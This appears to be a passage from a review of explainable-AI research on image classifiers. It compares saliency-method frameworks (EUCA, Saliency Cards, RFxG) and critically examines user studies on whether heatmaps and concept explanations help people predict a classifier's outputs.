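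Following EUCA, a designer would look first at the purpose, which combines an unexpected prediction with a wish to learn and to tell similar cases apart. EUCA recommends the counterfactual example for this and mentions the decision tree as an aid to comparison. It also warns that counterfactual examples can confuse people in recognition tasks and may be better held back until the user asks. The designer would therefore make wren cards in all the suitable forms and watch beginners sort them before choosing. The cards would include attribution, because participants who disagreed with the AI often asked for its key features. The outcome could well be a heatmap in the middle of the screen with one short rule about the eyebrow, and the counterfactual example behind a button. That would be nearly the opposite of the other framework's screen, which has the contrast in the middle and no heatmap.

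Most of the Merlin users would have chosen neither. Their favourite was the prototype, which has no card of its own in EUCA, though Jin and colleagues suggest combining similar examples with attribution in this way. It would be a poor choice for this beginner. The mock-up matched parts of the photograph to parts of the species that Merlin had named, so it would have shown how a Marsh Wren resembles a House Wren. That answers the Why question, but it leaves out the eyebrow and makes the wrong identification more convincing. One participant foresaw this danger and said that a persuasive explanation of a mistake would be "detrimental" to people who were trying to learn.

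### What a preference can establish

None of these studies measured whether people did better with an explanation than without one. They record what people say they want, and some of the responses suggest how those preferences can mislead. Participants in EUCA chose feature attribution to help them lower their risk of diabetes because they took it to be causal. In the Merlin interviews, one participant inferred from the heatmap that the app had misidentified a Marsh Wren because the map did not highlight the areas that distinguish one wren from another. The reasoning was good, but Kim and colleagues had designed the heatmap without access to the model, so it contained no information about why Merlin answered "House Wren". Two participants did worry about whether the explanations were faithful to the model, and both already knew about explainable AI.

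Another weakness of mock-ups and placeholder cards is that people react to their content as well as their form. Jin and colleagues noticed that a few participants had picked a card because of the particular features on it. They could not separate the effects of form, content, layout and task, and they advise against choosing an explanation directly from their counts. The same doubt applies to the coarse heatmaps in the Merlin study. Real Grad-CAM maps are coarse too, so the complaint about coarseness is probably sound, but people might have reacted very differently to a map that picked out the eyebrow.

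Users' complaints about an explanation are generally better evidence than their praise. If half of a group of willing, interested users see only that a heatmap covers the bird, maps of this kind will probably not help them identify birds. Praise is harder to interpret because users may like an explanation for many reasons besides understanding the model better.

The probes provide a list of things to measure. If birders want explanations in order to know when to trust Merlin, an experimenter can count how often they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. If they want to learn, the experimenter can test whether they can identify new birds once they no longer have the app. Kim and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which explanations helped novices learn to tell birds apart, though with only two species to choose from each time. If birders want to take better pictures,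 the experimenter can compare Merlin's accuracy on photographs they took before and after seeing the explanations. An explanation could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

A probe can also be a working model that people explore for themselves. In *Explainability via Interactivity?*, Wang and An (2021) gave 30 design students a phone app that labels whatever the camera sees and uses a class activation map to mark the most influential regions with red squares. They interviewed three of the students in depth. All three had collected impressive or funny results and had begun to guess at causes and test their guesses. One of them, Sam, photographed his smartwatch with the clock face lit, and the model was 82.3 per cent confident that it was a digital watch; with the screen dark, confidence fell to 29.1 per cent. When he took the watch off, the model labelled it a remote control. He suspected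 that the model relied on the arm, so he strapped the watch around a bottle, and the model recognised it again.

Nobody had asked Sam what sort of explanation he preferred, but he tested the model with a series of "What if" questions, a type that had hardly come up in the IBM interviews. It is uncertain how much the red squares contributed, because Wang and An had no comparison group that used the app without them, and the labels and confidence figures would have been enough for Sam's experiments.

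## Matching saliency methods to users' questions: Saliency Cards and the RFxG taxonomy

Teams that use saliency maps must also choose an attribution method, and many have little basis for choosing. In the *Position* survey, 52.9 per cent of practitioners gave ease of implementation or documentation as a reason for their choice, 29.4 per cent gave rigorous research backing, and 44.1 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Two frameworks are meant to make the choice less arbitrary. Saliency Cards describe each method by properties whose importance depends on the use. The Reference-Frame × Granularity taxonomy (RFxG) starts from the question the map should answer.

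### Ten attributes of a saliency method

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of an ideal saliency method that passes every test. A saliency map reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so every method discards information, and which losses are acceptable depends on the user. They identified ten attributes, in three groups, from 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations.

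Methodology covers how the method computes the map:

- Determinism: whether the same input, label and model always produce the same map. LIME can produce a different one each time because it greys out superpixels at random.
- Hyperparameter dependence: how much the map depends on settings that the user has to choose.
- Model agnosticism: whether the method can do without access to the inside of the model.
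- Computational efficiency: how much computation one map takes.
- Semantic directness: how easily one can explain what the scores mean to someone who does not know the algorithm.

Sensitivity covers whether the map changes when it should:

- Input sensitivity: the map responds to changes in the input that alter the model's output, and ignores those that do not.
- Label sensitivity: the map changes when the user asks about a different label.
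- Model sensitivity: the map changes when the model changes in a meaningful way.

Perceptibility covers what a person sees:

- Minimality: how few unnecessary features the map marks.
- Perceptual correspondence: whether the parts that stand out to the eye are the parts with high scores, with no misleading artefacts.

Researchers usually group input sensitivity, label sensitivity and model sensitivity together as faithfulness. One developer of saliency methods began an interview expecting faithfulness from every method, then concluded that the job required label and model sensitivity but not input sensitivity.

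Here is a short card for two of the methods, based mostly on Boggust and colleagues' comparison. The label and model rows use results from Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests.

| Attribute | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Yes | Yes, unless the baseline is random |
| Hyperparameter dependence | Choice of layer; way of enlarging the map | Baseline; approximation of the integral |
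| Model agnosticism | Needs gradients and a convolutional layer | Needs gradients |
| Computational efficiency | About 0.01 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Semantic directness | Positive part of an internal layer's feature maps, weighted by gradients | Gradient accumulated between baseline and input |
| Input sensitivity | Few tests | Many tests, mixed results |
| Label sensitivity | Map changes after training on scrambled labels | Mixed results |
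| Model sensitivity | Map changes when weights are random | Scores change, but the object's outline remains |
| Minimality | Inconclusive | Poor, better with SmoothGrad |
| Perceptual correspondence | Failed at least one test | Failed at least one test |

The times are order-of-magnitude figures for one photograph, one network and one graphics processor. The difference hardly matters for a single map, but one of the interviewed researchers computes maps for entire datasets.

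The baseline matters much more. With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. Black pixels in an X-ray can carry meaning, and Boggust and colleagues give the example of a bone fracture. If a software vendor kept this default, its maps could never highlight those pixels. A radiologist could not discover this from the heatmap but could read it on the saliency card.

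Boggust and colleagues also used the cards to look for gaps in the field, and they report that no method they surveyed was both model-agnostic and computationally efficient. Their timings make this doubtful. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence. It needs only the model's outputs, so it is model-agnostic, and they list it at about 0.1 seconds, the same as Integrated Gradients. LIME and Kernel SHAP take around 10 seconds. Whether there is a gap depends on how fast a method must be to count as efficient.

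A more serious gap is in testing the attributes that concern the viewer. Researchers have tested perceptual correspondence far less than input or model sensitivity, and nobody has a test for semantic directness. Many existing perceptual tests are overlap scores, which favour plausible saliency maps.

### Nine users and their priorities

To find out whether the cards help, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people by video for 30 to 60 minutes each. Three were machine-learning researchers and three developed saliency methods; the others were a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All but the radiologist had used saliency methods. They ranked the ten attributes by importance to their work and then looked at example cards. The radiologist discussed five of the attributes using chest X-rays.

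All eight experienced users had chosen methods for their popularity in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. They rarely considered how the algorithms differed and were often unsure whether they had picked a suitable one. Most were specialists, and some develop saliency methods professionally, so it would be unreasonable to expect a hospital or a small company to choose more carefully.

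Their priorities conflicted. The biologist needed minimality because biochemist colleagues would otherwise have to check the interactions among hundreds of amino acids. But a developer who studied a few inputs by hand wanted the map to show every relevant feature, to avoid missing a spurious correlation. Two people called minimality essential and four called it unimportant. The four included the radiologist, who was used to noise in medical images, although designers often assume that clinicians want a clean map.

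Participants also disagreed about determinism. The radiologist worried that slight changes in the map between runs could skew a diagnosis, whereas one developer saw the variation as a way to find several sets of features that were each sufficient for the model's prediction. A researcher who tests models by altering backgrounds considered input sensitivity essential, while a developer who works only with unaltered data considered it unimportant. Boggust says in MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* that no two participants had the same priorities, even when they had the same role.

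Most of the agreement was among researchers. All six machine-learning researchers and saliency developers called model sensitivity essential, while the consultant thought it only nice to have and the biologist thought it unimportant. The biologist also doubted the tests for it, because randomizing a redundant layer may not meaningfully change the model, and a good method would then fail the test for leaving its saliency map unchanged.

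Participants could use the cards to compare methods and pick one in a few minutes. I don't take this as evidence that they picked well.

Boggust and colleagues had no comparison group that chose methods without the cards, and nobody checked whether the chosen methods worked better on the participants' tasks. Four of the nine participants came from the researchers' professional network. Most participants select or build saliency methods, so the interviews provide little evidence about the people who will look at the resulting heatmaps.

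Later proposals extend the card idea to measurement. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) adds a quantitative section to the description of a method, and *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) documents the metrics, including when a measurement is valid.

### One husky, four questions

None of the ten attributes records what the user wants to know. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, make this the starting point of RFxG, which sorts explanations along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why this?") or contrastive ("why this and not that?"). The granularity is either a fine class, such as husky, or a broad group, such as dog. A photograph of a husky therefore raises at least four questions:

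| | Pointwise | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Why husky? | Why husky and not Shih-tzu? |
| Group | Why dog? | Why dog and not cat? |

Mixed questions are possible as well, such as "Why husky and not another dog?"

Suppose an ordinary heatmap for "husky" marks the dog's muzzle and fur in red. The fur may distinguish a husky from a Shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, while the muzzle may be good evidence for "dog" but useless for telling breeds apart. Because the heatmap marks both in the same way, a viewer can take it as an answer to any of the four questions. Something similar probably led Merlin users to complain that a heatmap was "just highlighting the bird". They wanted to know why the app had chosen one wren over another, but the heatmap looked like an answer to "Why bird?"

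Real maps can be just as ambiguous. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, and the map for each label showed both animals. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of a screwdriver for which a network gave "screwdriver" a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels were almost identical, but contrastive maps highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

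### How to make a map contrastive

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had already adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?" The simplest way to do so is to explain a difference between two scores, S(P) − S(Q), in place of the single score S(P). Elisha and colleagues use this to adapt methods that have no contrastive version of their own. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, Grad-CAM's weight for each filter becomes αₖ(P) − αₖ(Q), and the map becomes

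Σₖ αₖ(P)Aᵏ − Σₖ αₖ(Q)Aᵏ

The contrastive map is the ordinary map for class P minus the ordinary map for class Q, with negative values kept in both. Elisha and colleagues also leave out the final ReLU, because negative values in the result mark regions that favour Q. If P is husky and Q is Shih-tzu, a muzzle that scores 5 for both breeds scores 0 in the contrastive map, even if it was the brightest region in both ordinary maps. Ears that score 3 for husky and −1 for Shih-tzu score 4.

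Contrasting a class with a group is harder. For "Why husky and not another dog?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other dogs' scores from husky's. If there are nine other breeds and a feature adds 1 to the raw score of every breed, the result is 1 − 9 = −8, so a feature that all dogs share counts as strong evidence against husky when it should cancel out. Xie and colleagues avoid this by giving a group C the score log Σ exp(S(c)), summed over its members. When a feature raises every member's score by 1, the group's score also rises by 1, so the feature cancels out.

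A map can even be contrastive without anyone having intended it. Classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(P) = exp(S(P)) / Σ exp(S(c)), and its gradient is

∂p(P)/∂x = p(P) · (∂S(P)/∂x − Σ p(c) · ∂S(c)/∂x)

The second term subtracts the gradients of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Starting the backward pass from the probability therefore produces a map that compares the class with its most likely alternatives, while starting from the raw score produces a pointwise map. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in their *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, regard this as the main value of the method they re-examined. They add that a test based on changes in probability will obviously favour maps computed from the probability.

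### The RFxG metrics and results

The usual deletion test tracks the probability of one class, so it covers only the question "Why husky?" Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for the other questions. Each metric blacks out the top 10 per cent of pixels in the map, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A larger area is better for all four metrics.

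| Metric | Question | Quantity tracked as pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why husky and not Shih-tzu? | Probability of husky minus probability of Shih-tzu |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why husky and not another dog? | Half of: the fall in husky plus the average rise across the group |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why dog? | Average fall across all dogs |
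| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why dog and not cat? | Half of: the average fall across dogs plus the average rise across cats |

CCS removes the pixels marked by the reverse map ("why Shih-tzu and not husky?"), so a good map widens the gap in favour of husky. Unlike the other three formulas, the CCS formula does not subtract the value for the intact image, which is a weakness. If the network already strongly favours husky, a map that marks only irrelevant background leaves that lead in place and can score well. The results do not include a random map, which would have been a useful control.

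The experiments used photographs from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC, and four networks: two convolutional ones (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and two sizes of vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Elisha and colleagues count ten methods, five for each kind of network, but one of them, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), is in both sets. IIA extends Integrated Gradients by integrating over the network's internal layers as well as the input. These are the results for ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, with two older metrics for comparison:

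| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Deletion (lower is better) | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.45 | 5.23 | 46.48 | 36.35 | 11.35 | 7.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.79 | 4.65 | 42.14 | 32.97 | 14.62 | 8.08 |
| Score-CAM | 22.16 | 4.39 | 40.12 | 32.03 | 14.45 | 8.32 |
| SHAP | 16.38 | 3.41 | 32.27 | 27.00 | 20.12 | 5.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.76 | 2.79 | 27.59 | 23.22 | 18.33 | 7.50 |

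IIA came first on all four new metrics for every network and dataset. Three of the four people who developed RFxG also helped to develop IIA, which doesn't discredit the results but makes independent replication desirable. IIA came only third on CDROP, a contrastive metric from Xie and colleagues that penalises maps with large salient areas. Because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive, Elisha and colleagues conclude that CDROP may be at fault, reasoning that comes close to judging a metric by whether the expected method wins.

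They also infer from the high PGS and CGS scores that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes. The scores cannot be compared this way, because a network's probabilities add up to 1 and each group has at least five classes, so the average fall across a group can never exceed 0.2, while the gap in CCS can reach 1. A PGS of 46 therefore cannot be the formula's result expressed as a percentage, and the tables give no unit, so only scores within the same column can safely be compared.

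Within the columns, the methods rank in the same order for all four questions, and in nearly the same order on the deletion test. So the results give little reason to use one attribution method for "Why husky?" and another for "Why dog and not cat?" Instead, the score that the method explains has to change with the question. This is probably the most useful part of RFxG for a designer, and it does not depend on the metrics.

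### Evidence from people

Elisha and colleagues did not test RFxG on users, although they describe the framework as driven by user intent. For the contrasting class, they used whichever class the network ranked next within the same group, and they took the groups from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts. This can miss the contrast a user cares about. For example, screwdrivers and syringes are far apart in WordNet, as Xie and colleagues point out, yet the network confused them.

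Independent evidence, including the "Why not" questions that Liao and colleagues collected at IBM, supports the assumption that people want contrastive answers. The best evidence on whether people understand contrastive heatmaps comes from Xie and colleagues' own experiment. They identify the labels a network confuses by checking which ones often appear together among its top predictions. Their two-stage method first contrasts clusters of such labels, for example cello and violin against banjo and two kinds of guitar, and then contrasts the labels within each cluster.

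The 120 participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates with no experience of training such models. Each saw one of three kinds of map. They had to match two confusable labels, such as "ambulance" and "police van", to two heatmaps of the same photograph. Xie and colleagues first let them practise on other images with the same pair of labels and showed them the right answer after each guess.

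| Kind of map | Postgraduates correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map for each label | 45% | 40% |
| One-stage contrast | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary maps did not help with this task, even after practice. The two-stage maps made a large difference. Average confidence also rose, from 1.6 to 3.6 out of 5 among postgraduates and from 1.4 to 3.4 among undergraduates.

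The task favours contrastive maps, since nobody can match two nearly identical maps to two labels. It also doesn't show how participants found the answer. In the ambulance example, one map highlights a red cross, which participants could match to its label by common sense alone. The experiment shows that people can tell which label a contrastive map explains, which is necessary for the map to be useful. It did not test whether they could predict which label the network would choose for a new photograph, or notice when the network was wrong.

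Studies closer to those tasks have found less evidence that contrastive explanations help. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports on an earlier experiment with 26 people. Accuracy was 77.8 per cent with regions that distinguished one class from another, 74.3 per cent with ordinary important regions and 71.1 per cent with no explanation, but the differences were not significant at the usual levels. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, describe the findings on contrastive explanations in AI-assisted decisions as inconsistent.

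There is even less evidence for the granularity axis. Elisha and colleagues suggest that clinicians might prefer organ-level explanations and that patients might benefit more from explanations about a specific lesion. One could just as easily guess the reverse, and they have no data from either group.

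## Learning to predict a classifier from its heatmaps

Several research groups have tested whether studying a classifier's heatmaps makes people better at predicting its output on new images. Most used convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2020, so the results describe the image classifiers of that time.

### Cats, horses and LRP maps

For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning. They fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, to recognise 20 kinds of object. They deliberately accepted accuracy below the state of the art so that participants could discover the network's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

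Each participant predicted whether the network would detect the animal in 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". Before each prediction they could study 12 similar photographs from the training set. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants saw a heatmap beside each of these examples. Independently of that, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores, which made four groups of 16. The heatmaps came from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it. Nobody saw heatmaps for the 14 new photographs.

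Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. Participants with bar charts predicted about 60 per cent correctly, against about 56 per cent for those without, which is not a significant difference. The charts did not change the effect of the heatmaps. Average confidence was similar in all four groups.

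The network's errors were much harder to predict than its successes. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the correct detections, 46.9 per cent of the false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 42.9 per cent.

In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for false alarms and misses, 49.2 and 43.8 per cent. These probably belong to the participants with heatmaps, since they fit that group's total of 60.7 per cent if its accuracy on correct detections was also about 80 per cent. If so, nearly all of the benefit came in predicting the network's errors, and accuracy on misses rose from about 30 to 44 per cent. That help would be more valuable than the average suggests, although accuracy on both kinds of error would still be below the 50 per cent expected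 from guessing. The study can't settle this, because the order of the photographs was not fully counterbalanced and none of them showed the network correctly reporting that there was no animal.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. For each photograph, participants also listed features that they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues divided the answers into features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or the outline of the animal, and general attributes such as colour, background and image quality. Features that a heatmap could highlight made up 83.9 per cent of answers from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6 per cent from people who didn't. So the heatmaps directed attention to parts of the animal, but someone who knows that a horse's legs matter still can't tell from that whether the network will recognise a horse whose legs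 are half hidden. Heatmaps may also have drawn attention away from contrast or lighting, which can affect the output but have no location to highlight. And where the network had missed an animal, the heatmap was usually almost empty, so participants couldn't use it to work out what was lacking.

The doctoral thesis *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022) describes two earlier studies, one with 20 people in a laboratory and one with 64 people online. Heatmaps did not significantly improve predictions in either. In the online study, the examples had class scores close to that of the new photograph but did not necessarily look like it. Choosing examples that looked similar may explain why the later study found a benefit, but one significant result in three studies, at p = 0.045, is weak evidence that heatmaps help.

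The thesis then reports an easier task, in which 144 people saw a heatmap of the same photograph they were judging and placed the network's score on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They were right 17 per cent of the time without a heatmap, slightly below chance, and about 30 per cent of the time with one. Accuracy also rose significantly when the heatmap was replaced by the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Among the real attribution methods, LRP and a new occlusion method helped most, and Alqaraawi suggests that this is because their colours follow the score. LRP preserves the total score, so its map turned blue when the score was low. A participant could therefore judge the score from the colour without learning how the network recognises horses.

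### The Meta-predictor framework

Researchers call it leakage when an explanation reveals a classifier's output without showing how the classifier reached it. Suppose an attribution method highlighted the left half of every photograph the classifier called "husky" and the right half of every photograph it called "wolf". Anyone who saw the heatmaps would soon predict the classifier perfectly but would still not know how it tells the two apart.

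Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed their experiment to prevent this. They call the participant a Meta-predictor, because the participant's task is to predict a predictor. Let f be the classifier, Φ the attribution method and ψ the participant. The experiment has two phases:

1. In the learning phase, the participant studies K images. Each image x comes with the classifier's output f(x) and the explanation Φ(f, x).
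2. In the evaluation phase, the participant sees new images with neither output nor explanation and predicts the output. The prediction is correct if ψ(x) = f(x), whatever the image really shows.

The left-half, right-half code is useless in the second phase because there is no heatmap to decode. Only a rule about the images themselves, such as "the classifier predicts wolf when there is snow", still works.

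Participants completed three rounds, each with five images to study and seven to predict, so K was 5, 10 and then 15. During the test they could look back at the five images from the current round, which kept the task from becoming a test of memory. Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a hidden check that reused a just-studied image as a test image.

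Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had already withheld explanations during testing in a 2020 study using tabular data. But their participants saw the same items first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have improved the second score. Colin and colleagues assigned each person to a single condition. They also left out the true labels, which Hase and Bansal had shown during training, because participants don't need them to predict the classifier's output.

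One group, the baseline, studied the images and outputs without any explanation. Another received a control map from a model of human vision, showing which parts of a picture tend to catch the eye, regardless of the classifier. The control was needed because any colourful overlay might make people look harder or take the task more seriously, and so make any heatmap appear to work. If heatmaps helped only in this way, the control map would have worked too.

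The score compares participants who had explanations with those who did not:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a participant who has studied K images with explanations. The notation ψ⁽⁰⁾ is a little misleading, because it means a participant who has studied the same K images and outputs without explanations. A Utility-K of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of Utility-K against K, and with three rounds the published values match a plain average.

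For Grad-CAM in the experiment with huskies and wolves, the calculation is as follows:

| Round | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Baseline accuracy | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |
| Average | 82.5% | 61.6% | 1.34 |

Because Utility is a ratio, its maximum depends on the baseline group's accuracy. Perfect predictions would give a Utility of about 1.62 for huskies and wolves, but only 1.33 in a task where the baseline group averages 75 per cent. Comparing methods within one task is therefore safer than comparing scores across tasks.

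### Three scenarios

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 723 passed the screening, which left about 30 per condition in each of three scenarios.

In the first scenario, participants had to detect a bias. The classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, as in a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues. It was wrong on half of the images in the experiment, so a participant who named the right animal every time would predict its output correctly 50 per cent of the time. In the second, participants had to learn the classifier's strategy for sorting photographs of leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which lay people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, they had to understand the failures of ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet, which often confused kit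 foxes with red foxes. Half of its outputs were again wrong.

The table gives the Utility of each method, and a dagger marks a significant improvement over the baseline.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
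| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The control map did not help in any scenario, so engagement alone doesn't explain the gains. Colin and colleagues infer from the control group's low scores that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The differences are small, though, and in the leaf scenario the control group did slightly better than the baseline.

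Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient hardly helped there but was among the best methods for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the size of the relevant feature. Snow fills a large part of the picture, so a coarse Grad-CAM blob marks it well, while a gradient map shows only scattered specks. The leaf classifier seems to rely on veins or the leaf's edge, which are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid or a large occluding square. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant effect in both scenarios, a result of the sort that a saliency card should record.

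The husky scenario is also about as favourable to heatmaps as an experiment can be, and a shortcut that nobody suspects would be a harder test. The classifier followed one simple rule, and participants knew from the instructions that it made mistakes and that they had to work out its behaviour.

For the foxes, no method beat the baseline. Five of the six methods scored below 1, and the sixth scored exactly 1. The differences among the groups were not significant (F(7, 233) = 1.26). With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the scores show no sign of one.

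### Why the maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons.

One possible explanation was that the heatmaps for the foxes were unfaithful. But the deletion scores, computed for every method in every scenario, showed nothing unusual about the foxes. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, the methods with the best deletion scores were, if anything, among the less useful ones. Two other faithfulness metrics were no better at predicting Utility.

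Faithfulness may still matter to the user, because the six methods also differ in sharpness, noise and the size of the regions they mark, and any of these differences could hide its effect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness by itself in an experiment with 200 people. A simulated AI sorted artificial time series, plotted as curves, into Class A and Class B according to one known stretch of the curve. Since the true explanation was known, the researchers could build heatmaps that overlapped with it by exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the classes, as they could with photographs of dogs. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without it.

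Participants predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not fall further between 70 and 55 per cent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Lower correctness mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of them described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The heatmaps remained visible during the test, unlike in Colin and colleagues' design, although Baer and colleagues describe the two designs as alike. Their result suggests that large errors in a heatmap harm users, while the small differences in faithfulness between competing methods may not matter to them.

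The second possible reason was complexity, since a faithful map can still be too intricate to take in. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how far each map could be compressed as a JPEG file, because simpler pictures compress more. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies and wolves, but there was no clear result for the leaves. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why those maps failed.

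The third was that heatmaps lack information this task requires. A heatmap can show that the classifier relies on the ears, but not whether it relies on pointed ears or round ones, or on a narrow base or a broad one. Location was enough for the huskies and wolves, because anyone who sees a bright patch on the snow can tell that the snow is the evidence. Kit foxes and red foxes both have ears, a snout and fur in the same places, so location alone doesn't show how the classifier tells them apart. Three of the Merlin users had made the same complaint about heatmaps of birds.

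To test this idea, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that each method marked as most important and measured how alike they looked in the two classes. They used LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of how similar two image patches are. The similarity scores were 0.378 to 0.41 for the foxes and 0.241 to 0.309 for the huskies and wolves. Utility was lower when the regions were more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may no longer help above some threshold of similarity, however faithful or simple they are.

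The published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 over all 18 combinations of method and scenario. However, these combinations cover only three pairs of classes, and much of the correlation reflects the difference between the foxes and the other two pairs. Within the scenarios, the correlation is about −0.97 for the huskies and wolves, −0.6 for the leaves and −0.3 for the foxes, with six points each. The scenarios also differ in other ways, including how hard the task was without heatmaps and what kind of rule the classifier had learned.

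The leaf results do not fit the idea of a threshold well. Integrated Gradients significantly improved predictions for the leaves, even though its similarity score of 0.411 was as high as any score for the foxes. The correlation is therefore compatible with the "where but not what" argument but is weak evidence for it. The argument's logic and the birders' comments support it better.

The foxes may also have been hard for a reason unrelated to heatmaps. Colin and colleagues picked this pair because the network confused the two species so often. The differences between the images it labelled "kit fox" and those it labelled "red fox" may be too irregular for anybody to learn from 15 photographs. The baseline group averaged about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that participants would have scored by naming the correct species every time.

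### Adding the "what"

If heatmaps failed because they don't show what the network sees in the regions they highlight, explanations that do show this should succeed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tests this with the same protocol. Its method describes a class by its concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that the network has learned to respond to.

CRAFT begins by collecting images that the classifier assigns to a class and cutting many small crops from them. It records the network's internal activations for every crop in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and then approximates A by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

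A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. The user sees the crops where a concept is strongest and can usually name it. CRAFT measures how much a concept matters by varying its strength at random and calculating how much of the variation in the output is due to it. It can also draw a separate heatmap for each concept in a photograph. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the region behind the decision, but CRAFT attributes the decision to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people shovelling snow.

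Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with and without these local heatmaps, and compared it with ACE, an older method that finds concepts by clustering segments of images. They obtained the following Utility scores:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
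| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For the huskies and wolves, participants with the full version of CRAFT predicted the classifier correctly in 97.3 per cent of cases in the second round and 95.5 per cent in the third. The gap between 1.38 and 1.53 suggests that "what" and "where" work best together, though the advantage for the leaves is tiny. The baseline and attribution scores come from Colin and colleagues' experiment, so Fel and colleagues compared new participants with earlier ones. The framework allows this, and it saves money, but any difference between the two groups of participants would look like a difference between methods.

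The concept methods did worse than the heatmaps on the foxes. This weakens the "where but not what" argument, or at least the claim that it explains this failure. Perhaps CRAFT's concepts were also too crude to separate two kinds of fox. It is just as possible that the network's confusion of them follows no rule people can learn in a few minutes.

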